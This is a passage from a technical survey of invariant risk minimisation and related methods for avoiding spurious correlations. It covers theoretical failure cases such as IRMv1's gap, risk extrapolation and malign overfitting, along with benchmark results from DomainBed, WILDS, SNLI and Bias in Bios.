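core features: z_c ~ Gaussian(y·μ_c, σ_c²)
spurious features: z_s ~ Gaussian(y·μ_e, σ_e²)

Only μ_e and σ_e change between environments. The input x is an invertible mixture of z_c and z_s. The learner has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not from sampling error.

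When the mixture is linear, IRM's success depends on whether the number of environments, E, exceeds the number of spurious dimensions, d_s. If it does, every linear representation that meets the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. If E is at most d_s and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation uses the spurious features, meets the constraint and has a lower loss than the best predictor based on core features alone. IRM minimises loss under the constraint, so it selects that representation over the core-feature predictor.

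Suppose there is one core feature with mean y, where y is the label, and two spurious features, all with variance 1. In the first environment only the first spurious feature depends on the label, with mean 2y, and in the second environment only the second does, also with mean 2y. Neither spurious feature is invariant, but their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. The core feature alone gives 84% accuracy, and adding the sum raises this to 96%. If the first spurious feature's mean later changes to −2y while the second is independent of the label, the combined classifier's accuracy falls to 28%.

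A third environment would usually rule out the sum. A combination p of the spurious features appears invariant only if p·μ_e = σ_e²·c in every environment e, with the same constant c. With E environments and d_s spurious features, this gives E equations in d_s + 1 unknowns, so a non-zero solution always exists when E ≤ d_s and usually does not when E is larger.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can meet the constraint, and that it outperforms one that uses the core features when the combination of spurious features is informative enough. In the example, the sum alone scores 92%.

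Invariant risk minimisation needs two environments for a single biased word, but 101 for a dataset with 100 independent biases. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

### A non-linear predictor that evades the penalty

When the predictor can be non-linear, the number of training environments no longer determines whether invariant risk minimisation succeeds. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant on the training data but elsewhere behaves like one learned by ordinary training. They draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each environment and label, large enough to hold nearly all the samples. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the core features. Outside them, it also outputs the spurious features, and the classifier on top is the one that ordinary training would learn.

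With variance 1 and balls of radius √(ε·d_s), the share of training samples that fall outside is at most

exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8).

For 1,000 spurious dimensions and ε = 1.5, this share is about one sample in 37 trillion. The penalty shrinks with the square of the share, so no realistic amount of training data would be enough to distinguish this predictor from the invariant one.

In a new environment, the spurious features may fall outside every ball. With two training environments, the predictor matches an ordinarily trained one on all but 0.01% of inputs once the new environment's mean is about four times as far from the training means as a typical sample is from its own environment's mean. If the correlation also reverses strongly enough, the error rate exceeds 97%.

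The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. The representation has to change abruptly just outside the training data, and a network trained in the usual way may not tend to do that. The proof still rules out a guarantee based on the objective alone. Training environments that covered the whole range of spurious features would exclude the construction, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then do just as well.

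### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that invariant risk minimisation can fail with only two binary features. Let x₁ be a core feature and x₂ a spurious one, each equal to +1 or −1 and independent given the label y. Let A be the average of x₁y, which is the same in every environment, and B_e the average of x₂y in environment e. If a feature matches the label 90% of the time, its product with the label averages 0.8.

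Take a predictor f = ax₁ + bx₂ with squared error. The IRMv1 penalty is zero when the average of f² equals the average of fy in every environment, which works out as

a² + b² + 2abA·B_e = aA + b·B_e.

Since B_e differs between environments, the terms that contain it must match separately, so 2abA = b. One solution is b = 0, which gives the invariant predictor, a = A, or a predictor that always outputs zero. The other is

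a = 1/(2A), with b² = 1/2 − 1/(4A²).

This second solution relies on the spurious feature. It exists whenever A² is above one half, that is, when the core feature is wrong less than 14.6% of the time.

In the table, the core feature is right 90% of the time and the spurious feature is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The last column gives the loss when the spurious feature is right only 10% of the time.

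| Predictor | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Training loss | Loss after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.80 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.311 | 0.607 |
| IRMv1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.318 | 0.765 |

IRMv1 selects the predictor in the last row because it has zero penalty and a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. This predictor gives the spurious feature more weight than ordinary training does and performs worse after the reversal. Adding environments of the same kind would not help, since the solution does not depend on B_e.

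The exact version of IRM rejects this predictor. When the core feature points to +1 and the spurious feature to −1, the label is +1 in 69% of cases in the first environment and 75% in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both. IRMv1 misses the difference because it checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce the loss.

IRMv1 does not fail in this way on the running example or Coloured MNIST, because their core features predict the wrong label 25% of the time. In Coloured MNIST, these errors come from the label noise, which also made colour the better predictor in training.

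Kamath and colleagues identify two further problems that also affect exact IRM. A representation can be invariant while its loss still varies between environments, so the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss may not be the best one at test time. IRM is also sensitive to sampling noise. If the content cue is right for 75.2% of the pairs in one finite batch and 74.9% in another, it no longer satisfies the exact constraint, and any tolerance wide enough to admit it may also admit weakly spurious features.

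### Why the shortcut to IRMv1 breaks the invariance

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to IRM comparing environments only indirectly. IRM requires the average label at each output value o to equal a fixed function of o in every environment, so the environments agree only because they all match the same function. For squared error, that function is o itself.

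IRMv1 keeps only one consequence of this condition, that the average of oy equals the average of o² in each environment. The average of o² can differ between environments, so they no longer have to match a common value. In the example above, both averages are 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second, so the predictor satisfies IRMv1.

Their alternative, MRI, requires the average output for each label to be the same in every environment. Its practical version, MRI-v1, requires this only of the average of oy, the product of output and label. In the two-feature example this average is aA + b·B_e, so it is constant across environments only if b is zero. With a linear predictor, the constraint is linear in the weights, so if the loss is convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum.

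Huh and Baidya prove that in linear problems MRI-v1 removes all the spurious features when the environments outnumber the spurious dimensions and vary in enough directions. Their result requires as many environments as Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, but doesn't assume Gaussian features or binary labels. They also confirm that label noise matters with the usual classification loss. In a two-feature version of Coloured MNIST, all of IRMv1's local optima are invariant when the core feature is wrong 25% of the time, but some are not when it is wrong 10% of the time.

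MRI assumes that the labels and the core features have the same distribution in every environment, an assumption IRM was designed to avoid. It can therefore reject the content cue when only the mix of inputs changes, as can matching feature distributions within each label. The problem that Huh and Baidya call a fundamental flaw in IRM appears only when the classifier is restricted, as in IRMv1. Their result therefore explains the gap that Kamath and colleagues found but does not refute the exact formulation of IRM.

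### Equal losses and a game between environments

Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the gradient penalty with the variance of the losses. Its objective is

minimise over f: Σ_e R^e(f) + β · Var(R¹(f), …, R^E(f)),

where R^e is the loss in environment e and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the running example, the predictor that uses both cues has losses of 0.308 and 0.523 in the two batches, a variance of 0.0116. The content cue alone has a loss of 0.562 in both, and its total is lower once β exceeds about 25.

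REx also solves the two-feature problem on which IRMv1 fails. The losses in the two environments are equal only if b = 0 or a = 1/A. When A = 0.8, predictors with a = 1/A have a loss of at least 0.563, while the invariant predictor, which has b = 0, has a loss of 0.360.

However, equal losses can be the wrong requirement. In the IRM paper's regression with one cause and one effect, using both variables gave errors of 0.91 and 0.95, which are lower and closer together than the 10 and 20 from using the cause alone, so the spurious regression scores better on the REx objective at any β. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to REx and several similar objectives. The Gaussian example above illustrates their argument, because the sum of the two spurious features produces the same loss in both environments.

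*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps IRM's definition of invariance but reformulates training as a game. Each environment has its own classifier on the shared representation, and the predictor uses the average of these classifiers. Training adjusts one classifier at a time to lower its environment's loss, and stops at a Nash equilibrium, where changing any single classifier would not lower its environment's loss.

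If the classifiers can be added and rescaled freely, changing any one of them can turn their average into any other classifier. At an equilibrium, the average must therefore be optimal in every environment, which is the definition of an invariant predictor. Searching for an equilibrium avoids both the two-level optimisation and the gradient penalty. But the equilibria include every invariant predictor, even one that ignores the input, and with too few environments they include some that rely on spurious correlations.

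### Sample size compared with ordinary training

These results assume unlimited data. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) study how much data IRM needs. They use a version that minimises the training loss among predictors whose IRMv1 penalty is at most ε.

Under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the label's relation to the full input does not, IRM and ordinary training both approach the right predictor. For a large set H of candidate predictors, the sample sizes that guarantee a loss within ν of the best are

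ordinary training: (8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)
IRM: (8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ),

where L bounds the loss and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound for IRM is only 4% higher. Neither method has a real advantage in this case.

If the spurious feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ordinary training stays biased however much data it gets. IRM comes within a distance √ε of the right linear predictor with (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ) samples, where L′ bounds the gradient used in the penalty. Halving the distance divides ε by four, so the sample bound rises 16-fold.

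This is the clearest theoretical case for IRM, but it assumes that the environments satisfy a stronger form of the IRM paper's "general position" condition, which requires at least 20 environments for ten input dimensions. If the label depends on a polynomial of degree p in the core features, the number required grows with the pth power of the number of dimensions. The result is consistent with Kamath and colleagues' example, whose environments differ in only one quantity and so cannot satisfy the condition, however many there are.

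### When the core features determine the label

Many datasets come from people who label existing photographs. If the photographs show animals, the animal's shape determines the label, and the background adds nothing once the shape is known. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call such core features fully informative in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In the standard Coloured MNIST, by contrast, some labels are randomly flipped and the colour follows the flipped label, so the colour carries information about the label that the digit's shape lacks.

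Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each take the value 0 or 1. The core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature usually does. A linear classifier that gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.5, with a threshold of 0.75, labels all four combinations correctly. It is therefore optimal in every environment with these values, and adding more such environments would not rule it out. If the spurious feature later takes the value 2 when the core feature is 0, the weighted sum is 1, which is above the threshold, and the classifier gives the wrong label.

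Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that if the training data leave a gap between the two classes along the core features, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success in every new environment. Many boundaries fit inside the gap, and the training data don't determine which one is right for later examples that fall where the boundaries disagree. A guarantee requires later core features to stay within the range seen in training. Linear regression doesn't have this restriction, because the numerical labels determine the slope.

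If the core features stay within that range but the spurious ones may not, ordinary training and IRM can both still fail. The proposed remedy adds an information bottleneck, which selects, from the accurate and invariant predictors, the one whose output carries the least information, measured as entropy. If the spurious feature agrees with the core one 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while one that keeps only the core feature has 1 bit. Keeping only the spurious feature also takes 1 bit but causes errors.

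The bottleneck can make the wrong choice if used alone. If the label is a noisy function of two core features and one spurious feature predicts it better, the spurious feature has the lower entropy, and only the invariance constraint excludes it. The combined objective is

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² + κ Var(Φ) ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.0.

The variance of the output serves as a proxy for its entropy, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. For exact versions of these constraints, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that the method succeeds in linear classification when the core features are fully informative and the spurious features are a linear function of them plus noise. They also prove that it succeeds in linear regression when the core features are partially informative and there are more than twice as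 many environments as input dimensions.

The guarantee applies to solutions of the exact problem, which training does not always reach. On a linear test with fully informative features, the combined method made no errors with three environments but had a 43% error rate with six, while the bottleneck without the invariance penalty had 2%.

The bottleneck also speeds up training in cases where ordinary gradient descent would eventually drop the spurious feature. In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, by the time the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight has fallen to 0.001 with the bottleneck, it is still at least 0.09 with ordinary training.

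### Fitting the training data perfectly

Large networks can often fit every training example, which undermines these penalties. If every output equals its label, the loss is zero in every environment, and so are the IRMv1 gradient and the REx variance. The penalties are then the same whether the network uses the core feature, uses the spurious feature or has memorised the examples.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a stronger result, covering every learning method that fits the training data. Their model has two environments and Gaussian inputs with mean y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s, where μ_c is the core direction, μ_s is the spurious direction and θ is the strength of the spurious feature, set to 1 in the first environment. The inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples. They measure a linear classifier by its worst error over all values of θ from −1 to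 1.

They show that in some settings of this model, any classifier that separates the training data with a margin, however small, almost certainly has a worst-case error of at least 50%. In the same settings, a two-stage algorithm that does not fit all the training data gets the worst-case error as low as desired.

In the proof, the number of dimensions is so high that a classifier can learn μ_c and μ_s only through the training examples, so it is effectively a weighted sum of them, with each example's sign set by its label. The noise in different examples is nearly orthogonal, so fitting an example mostly requires giving it a positive weight. Positive weights add up the spurious direction along with the core one. If θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, cancelling the spurious direction takes a total weight of −1 on the first environment for every 2 on the second, and the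 classifier would then misclassify much of the first environment.

An invariant classifier that fits the training data exists in these settings, because the core direction separates the examples, but the data are not enough to identify it among all the others that fit. The theorem covers balanced environments and very small margins only when the spurious signal is considerably stronger than the core signal. It applies to linear classifiers, so it is a reason for concern about deep networks but doesn't prove that they fail. Wald and colleagues did find in simulations that several popular methods for removing spurious features fit their training data perfectly when the model was large enough.

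### Finding the invariant direction, and environment diversity

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, under an unproven assumption, that finding the core feature can take too much computation even when the data determine it.

The assumption concerns a simpler problem without environments. An input Z has many coordinates, and the label Y depends on it only through v·Z, where v is an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Zhou and colleagues assume that a polynomial number of samples is enough to identify v by trying every candidate, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a direction even roughly aligned with it. They also assume that a program can generate such samples quickly without being given v. These assumptions are motivated by the planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in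 a random network, but they do not claim that the assumptions follow from that problem's hardness.

They then build each environment by drawing fresh samples of Z and Y and adding one spurious coordinate, W = μ_e·Y + noise, where μ_e differs between environments. The invariant direction is v with zero weight on W. Exhaustive search finds it from polynomially many samples. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated this direction would also find v in the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough for the construction.

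The hard part of this construction is finding the core feature, not removing the bias. The spurious coordinate is easy to spot because its correlation with the label differs between environments, and v would be just as hard to find if W were absent. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be hard because it contains an ordinary learning problem that is hard, not that separating core features from spurious ones is hard in itself. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which efficient methods work, such as when the spurious features' correlations with the label visibly change between environments while the core features' correlations stay fixed.

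Their other main result concerns how different the environments are, which they measure with a diversity parameter γ. At each value of the core features, they compute the average of each spurious feature in each environment, and find the largest gap in any feature's average between two environments. γ is the root mean square of this largest gap over the values of the core features. If the environments differ only by shifts in the means of the spurious features, γ is the largest shift in any one feature's mean between two environments.

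In a linear Gaussian model where each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and only the multiples change between environments, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E·γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of core dimensions and E the number of environments. Well below this number, no method can reliably locate the core features. Well above it, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/γ² and to one over the number of samples. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data needed. If the multiples are the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough.

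The 1/γ² result also requires comparable variation in every spurious direction, because γ can be large even when one spurious feature varies a great deal and the others hardly vary. Comparable variation takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

Zhou and colleagues' synthetic experiments used 20 dimensions, four of them core, and four environments by default, but the condition requires 17 environments. The experiments therefore illustrate the effect of diversity without testing the theorem. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features that the method picked correctly from 20% to 100%, and raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%.

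For real data, where nobody knows which features are spurious, they propose a substitute for γ. They measure how much each feature's correlation with the label ranges across environments, then take the median of these ranges over all features. When the median is low, they advise collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones. But the median can miss the biases in this field, because if only a few features out of hundreds are spurious, it stays near zero however much those few vary.

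## Experiments on the choice of environments, 2020 to 2026

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can detect a spurious feature only if its correlation with the label differs between the training environments, and in theory it needs more data when that difference is smaller. Many datasets come with ready-made environments, such as the hospital that took each scan, but spurious correlations may be equally strong in all of them. Since 2020, researchers have tested IRM both on ready-made environments and on environments they constructed to expose a particular bias.

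### DomainBed

Early papers on learning from several environments used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so their results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that compares 14 methods, including ordinary training, under the same conditions. Two of its seven image datasets are coloured and rotated versions of the MNIST digits. In the other five, the environments are categories such as artistic styles or the locations of wildlife cameras.

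In each test, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment and trained on the rest. They gave every method the same tuning budget of 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalty. They ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total.

Someone then has to choose among the 20 combinations without seeing the hidden environment. DomainBed compares three ways of doing so:

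- accuracy on held-back examples from the training environments
- accuracy on a training environment left out of training, averaged over each choice of environment to leave out
- accuracy on examples from the hidden environment itself, which is not a valid way to compare methods but shows what better tuning might achieve

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, followed by accuracy on Coloured MNIST.

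| Method | Tuned on held-back examples | Tuned on a left-out environment | Tuned on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6%, 51.5% | 63.2%, 36.7% | 68.7%, 57.8% |
| IRM | 65.4%, 52.0% | 62.0%, 40.3% | 66.9%, 67.7% |
| Risk extrapolation | 65.6%, 51.8% | 60.6%, 36.9% | 68.2%, 67.0% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1%, 51.5% | 63.4%, 40.7% | 67.7%, 57.0% |
| CORAL | 67.5%, 51.5% | 65.0%, 39.7% | 69.2%, 58.6% |

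CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, had the highest average in all three columns. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, although CORAL beat it by 1.8 points when they tuned on a left-out environment. No method's improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant. Most of the methods have settings that turn them into ordinary training, which helps explain why the scores are so close. Using a larger network raised the average by 3.7 points, more than any of the methods did.

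IRM averaged 1.2 to 1.8 points below ordinary training. With tuning on held-back examples, most of the gap came from the DomainNet dataset, where IRM scored 33.9% and ordinary training 40.9%.

The Coloured MNIST scores average over each choice of hidden environment, so they are not comparable with those in the original IRM paper. In these scores, IRM had a ten-point lead, but only when the hidden environment was used for tuning. When the hidden environment is the one with reversed colours, colour still predicts the label better than shape does on held-back training examples, so tuning on those examples favours settings that leave the bias in place. Tuning on a left-out environment leaves each network only one of the three environments to train on, since another is already hidden, so IRM has nothing to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it comes with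 a way to choose its settings.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, a 2024 paper, points out that DomainBed may leak information about the test data, because its designers could have used that data to choose the range of settings to search. DomainBed also allows different settings for each hidden environment, but a designer facing many unknown environments could not tailor the settings to each one.

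Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted in the first version of their paper that Coloured MNIST differs from the other six datasets, in which the environment changes how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a cartoon of a dog and a photograph of a dog are both labelled as dogs. DomainBed therefore mainly tests how well methods cope with new kinds of images, and Coloured MNIST is its only clear test of removing a bias.

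### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets whose environments come from real applications. They ran IRM on nine, leaving out an object detection task to which it does not easily apply. The table gives results on the shifted test data using each dataset's own measure, and higher is always better.

| Task | Environments | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
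| Animal species in photographs | Cameras | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospitals | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Laboratory batches | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Properties of molecules | Molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| Toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | 56.0 | 66.3 |
| Land use in satellite images | Years and regions | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban and rural areas | 0.45 | 0.43 |
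| Sentiment of product reviews | Reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Code completion | Code repositories | 67.9 | 64.3 |

IRM did worse than ordinary training on eight of the nine datasets. Koh and colleagues attribute the exception, toxic comments, to their implementation, which sampled comments about minority groups more often. Group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst environment, scored higher still on that dataset, at 70.0%.

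Poor tuning is a less likely explanation here than in DomainBed, because Koh and colleagues tuned on separate data with a shift similar to the one in the test data. The molecule dataset has plenty of environments (120,084), but they contain fewer than four molecules each on average, so any estimate of the gradient in a single environment is very noisy. This may have contributed to IRM's poor result on that dataset.

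The shifts did lower the accuracy of models trained in the ordinary way. On the tumour slides, accuracy was 93.2% on the training hospitals and 70.3% on the new one. But IRM can help only if the model relied on a spurious feature whose correlation with the label varied between the training hospitals, and such a drop does not prove that it did.

### Environments built from a known bias

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested IRM on natural language inference (NLI), using environments built to differ in the strength of a known bias. They started with an artificial task that earlier work had used to test adversarial training, in which the model matches two strings by their first letter. They flipped some of the training labels and added a letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. With ordinary training,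 the model scored 85.3% on the training data and 0% when the added letter always pointed to the wrong label. With IRM, it scored 75.4% and 100%.

The advantage was smaller on real sentences. Dranker and colleagues added a marker to each SNLI hypothesis and then fine-tuned BERT. The marker matched the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The table gives accuracy at three levels of agreement between marker and label in the test data. At 33% agreement, the marker is uninformative.

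| Training | 80% agreement | 33% agreement | 0% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with markers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM, with markers | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Ordinary, without markers | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

IRM recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that ordinary training lost to the marker. There was less to recover than in the artificial task because BERT can predict about 90% of SNLI labels from the sentences, while the marker is right only 80% of the time, so ordinary training had less to gain from the marker. BERT's high accuracy on the sentences may also explain why IRM kept part of the bias. In Kamath and colleagues' linear example, IRMv1 retains the spurious feature when the core feature is rarely wrong, though this is only suggestive for BERT.

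Building environments from a bias that already exists in the data takes more work. Dranker and colleagues first trained a model on the biased feature alone, such as the hypothesis without the premise. They classed an example as unbiased if this model gave the three labels nearly equal probabilities. From the rest, they dropped examples where the model's top two labels had similar probabilities, then classed the others as aligned with the bias if the model predicted the label correctly and misaligned if it did not. They sampled from the three groups to build environments with the bias they wanted.

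For example, an environment of 10,000 pairs might have 8,000 biased pairs, 90% of them aligned, which gives 7,200 aligned, 800 misaligned and 2,000 unbiased pairs. A second environment with the same number of biased pairs, but only 70% of them aligned, would have 5,600 aligned, 2,400 misaligned and 2,000 unbiased pairs.

On these natural biases, IRM again beat ordinary training on out-of-distribution data, but the gain was small and varied widely between random seeds. The gain also depended on a strong bias, a large share of biased examples and plenty of training data. When any of these was lacking, IRM became less stable and ordinary training did better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dranker and colleagues also found little benefit from using MNLI's text genres as environments, but more from environments that differed in a known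 bias.

Using a hypothesis-only model to build the environments gives up one of IRM's main advantages, that the designer does not have to model the bias. The designer could use the same model directly in a product of experts.

### Inferring environments from a model's errors

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method, EIIL, for data without environments and without a separate model of the bias. It has three steps:

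1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM, or another method that needs environments, on the resulting split.

With two classes, the second step separates the examples that the reference model gets right from those it gets wrong. In the running example, a model trained the ordinary way relies on the word "not", so the split separates the 800 pairs where "not" agrees with the label from the other 200. The word "not" then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while the content cue is correct 75% of the time in both. The IRMv1 penalty on a predictor that uses only "not" rises from 0.019 in each of the original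 two batches to 0.077 in one environment and 1.23 in the other, which makes the bias much easier to detect.

Creager and colleagues prove that this split violates the invariance condition as much as possible if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature. On Coloured MNIST, where ordinary training produces a model that relies almost entirely on colour, IRM had higher test accuracy with the inferred environments than with the original ones. On Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, the method raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 18% relative to ordinary training.

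EIIL fails if the reference model relies mainly on the core feature. Suppose the content cue were right 90% of the time and "not" still 80%. The reference model would then rely on the content cue, and the split would separate the pairs where that cue is right from those where it is wrong. "Not" would be right 80% of the time in both environments, so IRM would keep "not" and discard the content. SNLI with added markers resembles this case, because BERT predicts the label better from the sentences than from the marker. EIIL therefore does not require known environments, but it does assume that ordinary training prefers the spurious feature.

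Large networks eventually fit all their training examples, which leaves no errors to split on, so the designer has to stop training the reference model early. Deciding when to stop can require validation data with known environments, which the designer lacks.

XRM, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides training data into two environments using networks' errors on examples they have not trained on. It first splits the data into random halves and trains one network on each. Each network also predicts labels for the other half. When it makes a confident mistake there, the other network may train on the mistaken label instead of the true one, which pushes both networks further towards the spurious feature. At the end, an example goes into one environment if the network that did not train on it misclassifies it, and into the other environment if that network classifies it correctly.

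This avoids the need to stop training early, but it assumes that confident mistakes on unseen examples come from the spurious feature. Wrong labels or a misleading core feature can also cause such mistakes.

### Three sources of spurious correlation in text

The most favourable results for IRM on text come from Grunenwald and colleagues, who tested whether its success depends on how the spurious correlation arises. They used a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to turn each text into a vector of 768 numbers. They then fitted a linear classifier to these vectors, using either ordinary training or IRMv1.

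The three tasks were predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. For each task, Grunenwald and colleagues created a spurious correlation in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** They inserted a word tied to one of the classes throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They also gave 20% of the training examples a wrong label, so that the text itself would be a less reliable guide.
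- **Confounding:** A hidden variable influenced both the training label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always in the test.
- **Selection bias:** They chose which texts to include so that an existing feature, such as length or star rating, fitted the label in 70% of one environment, 90% of the other and none of the test.

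| Source of correlation and task | Out-of-distribution accuracy, ordinary training | Out-of-distribution accuracy, IRM | In-distribution accuracy, ordinary training | In-distribution accuracy, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, reviews | 11.7% | 67.2% | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| Label-generated, news | 41.7% | 79.8% | 81.0% | 76.9% |
| Label-generated, films | 14.7% | 72.8% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| Confounding, reviews | 50.1% | 63.8% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
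| Confounding, news | 24.4% | 69.9% | 86.2% | 74.5% |
| Confounding, films | 62.2% | 69.1% | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| Selection bias, reviews | 54.4% | 72.1% | 84.3% | 78.8% |
| Selection bias, news | 75.6% | 83.6% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| Selection bias, films | 20.9% | 70.1% | 79.4% | 71.6% |

IRM did better out of distribution in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points in distribution. Even a small difference between the environments was often enough for IRM to start discarding the bias, and larger differences tended to help more.

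The results for confounding are less secure than they appear in the table. In a separate search for the best penalty weight, Grunenwald and colleagues ran each task at four levels of label noise. Even with the best weight for each case, IRM scored about one to three points below ordinary training in all 12 confounding cases. The paper nevertheless describes IRM as consistently ahead in that search.

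In the same search, adding label noise increased IRM's advantage over ordinary training. On news articles with a label-generated word and no noise, ordinary training scored 80.7% out of distribution and IRM scored 73.3% at the penalty weight used in the main experiments. With 20% noise, ordinary training scored 41.0% and IRM 80.2%. On the other two tasks, IRM was ahead even without noise, by 26 points on reviews and 17 on films, and 20% noise widened its lead to 56 and 58 points.

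### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. They paired professions that are mostly male in the data with ones that are mostly female, such as physician and nurse. The classifier is not given gender but can infer it from names and pronouns. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the usual gender of the profession in 99% of one training environment, 80% of the other and none of the test set. They also switched 25% of the training labels.

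Average accuracy over ten pairs was 43.35% with ordinary training and 78.78% with IRM. On the five pairs whose biographies were most alike, IRM raised accuracy from 28.3% to 72.3%. On five of the most dissimilar pairs, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 85.3%. Ordinary training did better on these pairs because it could use more differences in the text besides gender. IRM improved accuracy on every pair, but it reached only 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals, which is worse than guessing.

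The last test replaced some actors' names in film reviews with Morgan Freeman's, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler's, mostly in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. DistilBERT may already have associated these names with positive or negative sentiment, unlike the words inserted in the earlier experiments. The table compares ordinary training with IRM at a penalty weight of 100.

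| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

Adding a misleading name lowered accuracy, averaged over the two classes, by 18.6 points with ordinary training and by 4.9 points with IRM. However, accuracy with IRM was lower on unmodified reviews and overall. A weaker penalty of 10 raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.

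The average of 4.9 points also combines two opposite effects. Adding Freeman's name to negative reviews lowered IRM's accuracy by 14.8 points, while adding Sandler's to positive reviews raised it by 5.1. The penalty had only partly removed the first association and had reversed the second. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two associations differed in strength in DistilBERT, so a single penalty weight could not correct both.

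### Why the results differ from DomainBed's

These gains do not overturn DomainBed's findings, because Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM under much more favourable conditions. They constructed environments in which a chosen bias varied in strength, then reversed that bias in the test. They also selected the penalty weight for the nine main settings by accuracy on out-of-distribution data. DomainBed treats this kind of tuning as invalid for comparing methods, and in its experiments IRM had a clear lead on Coloured MNIST only with this tuning.

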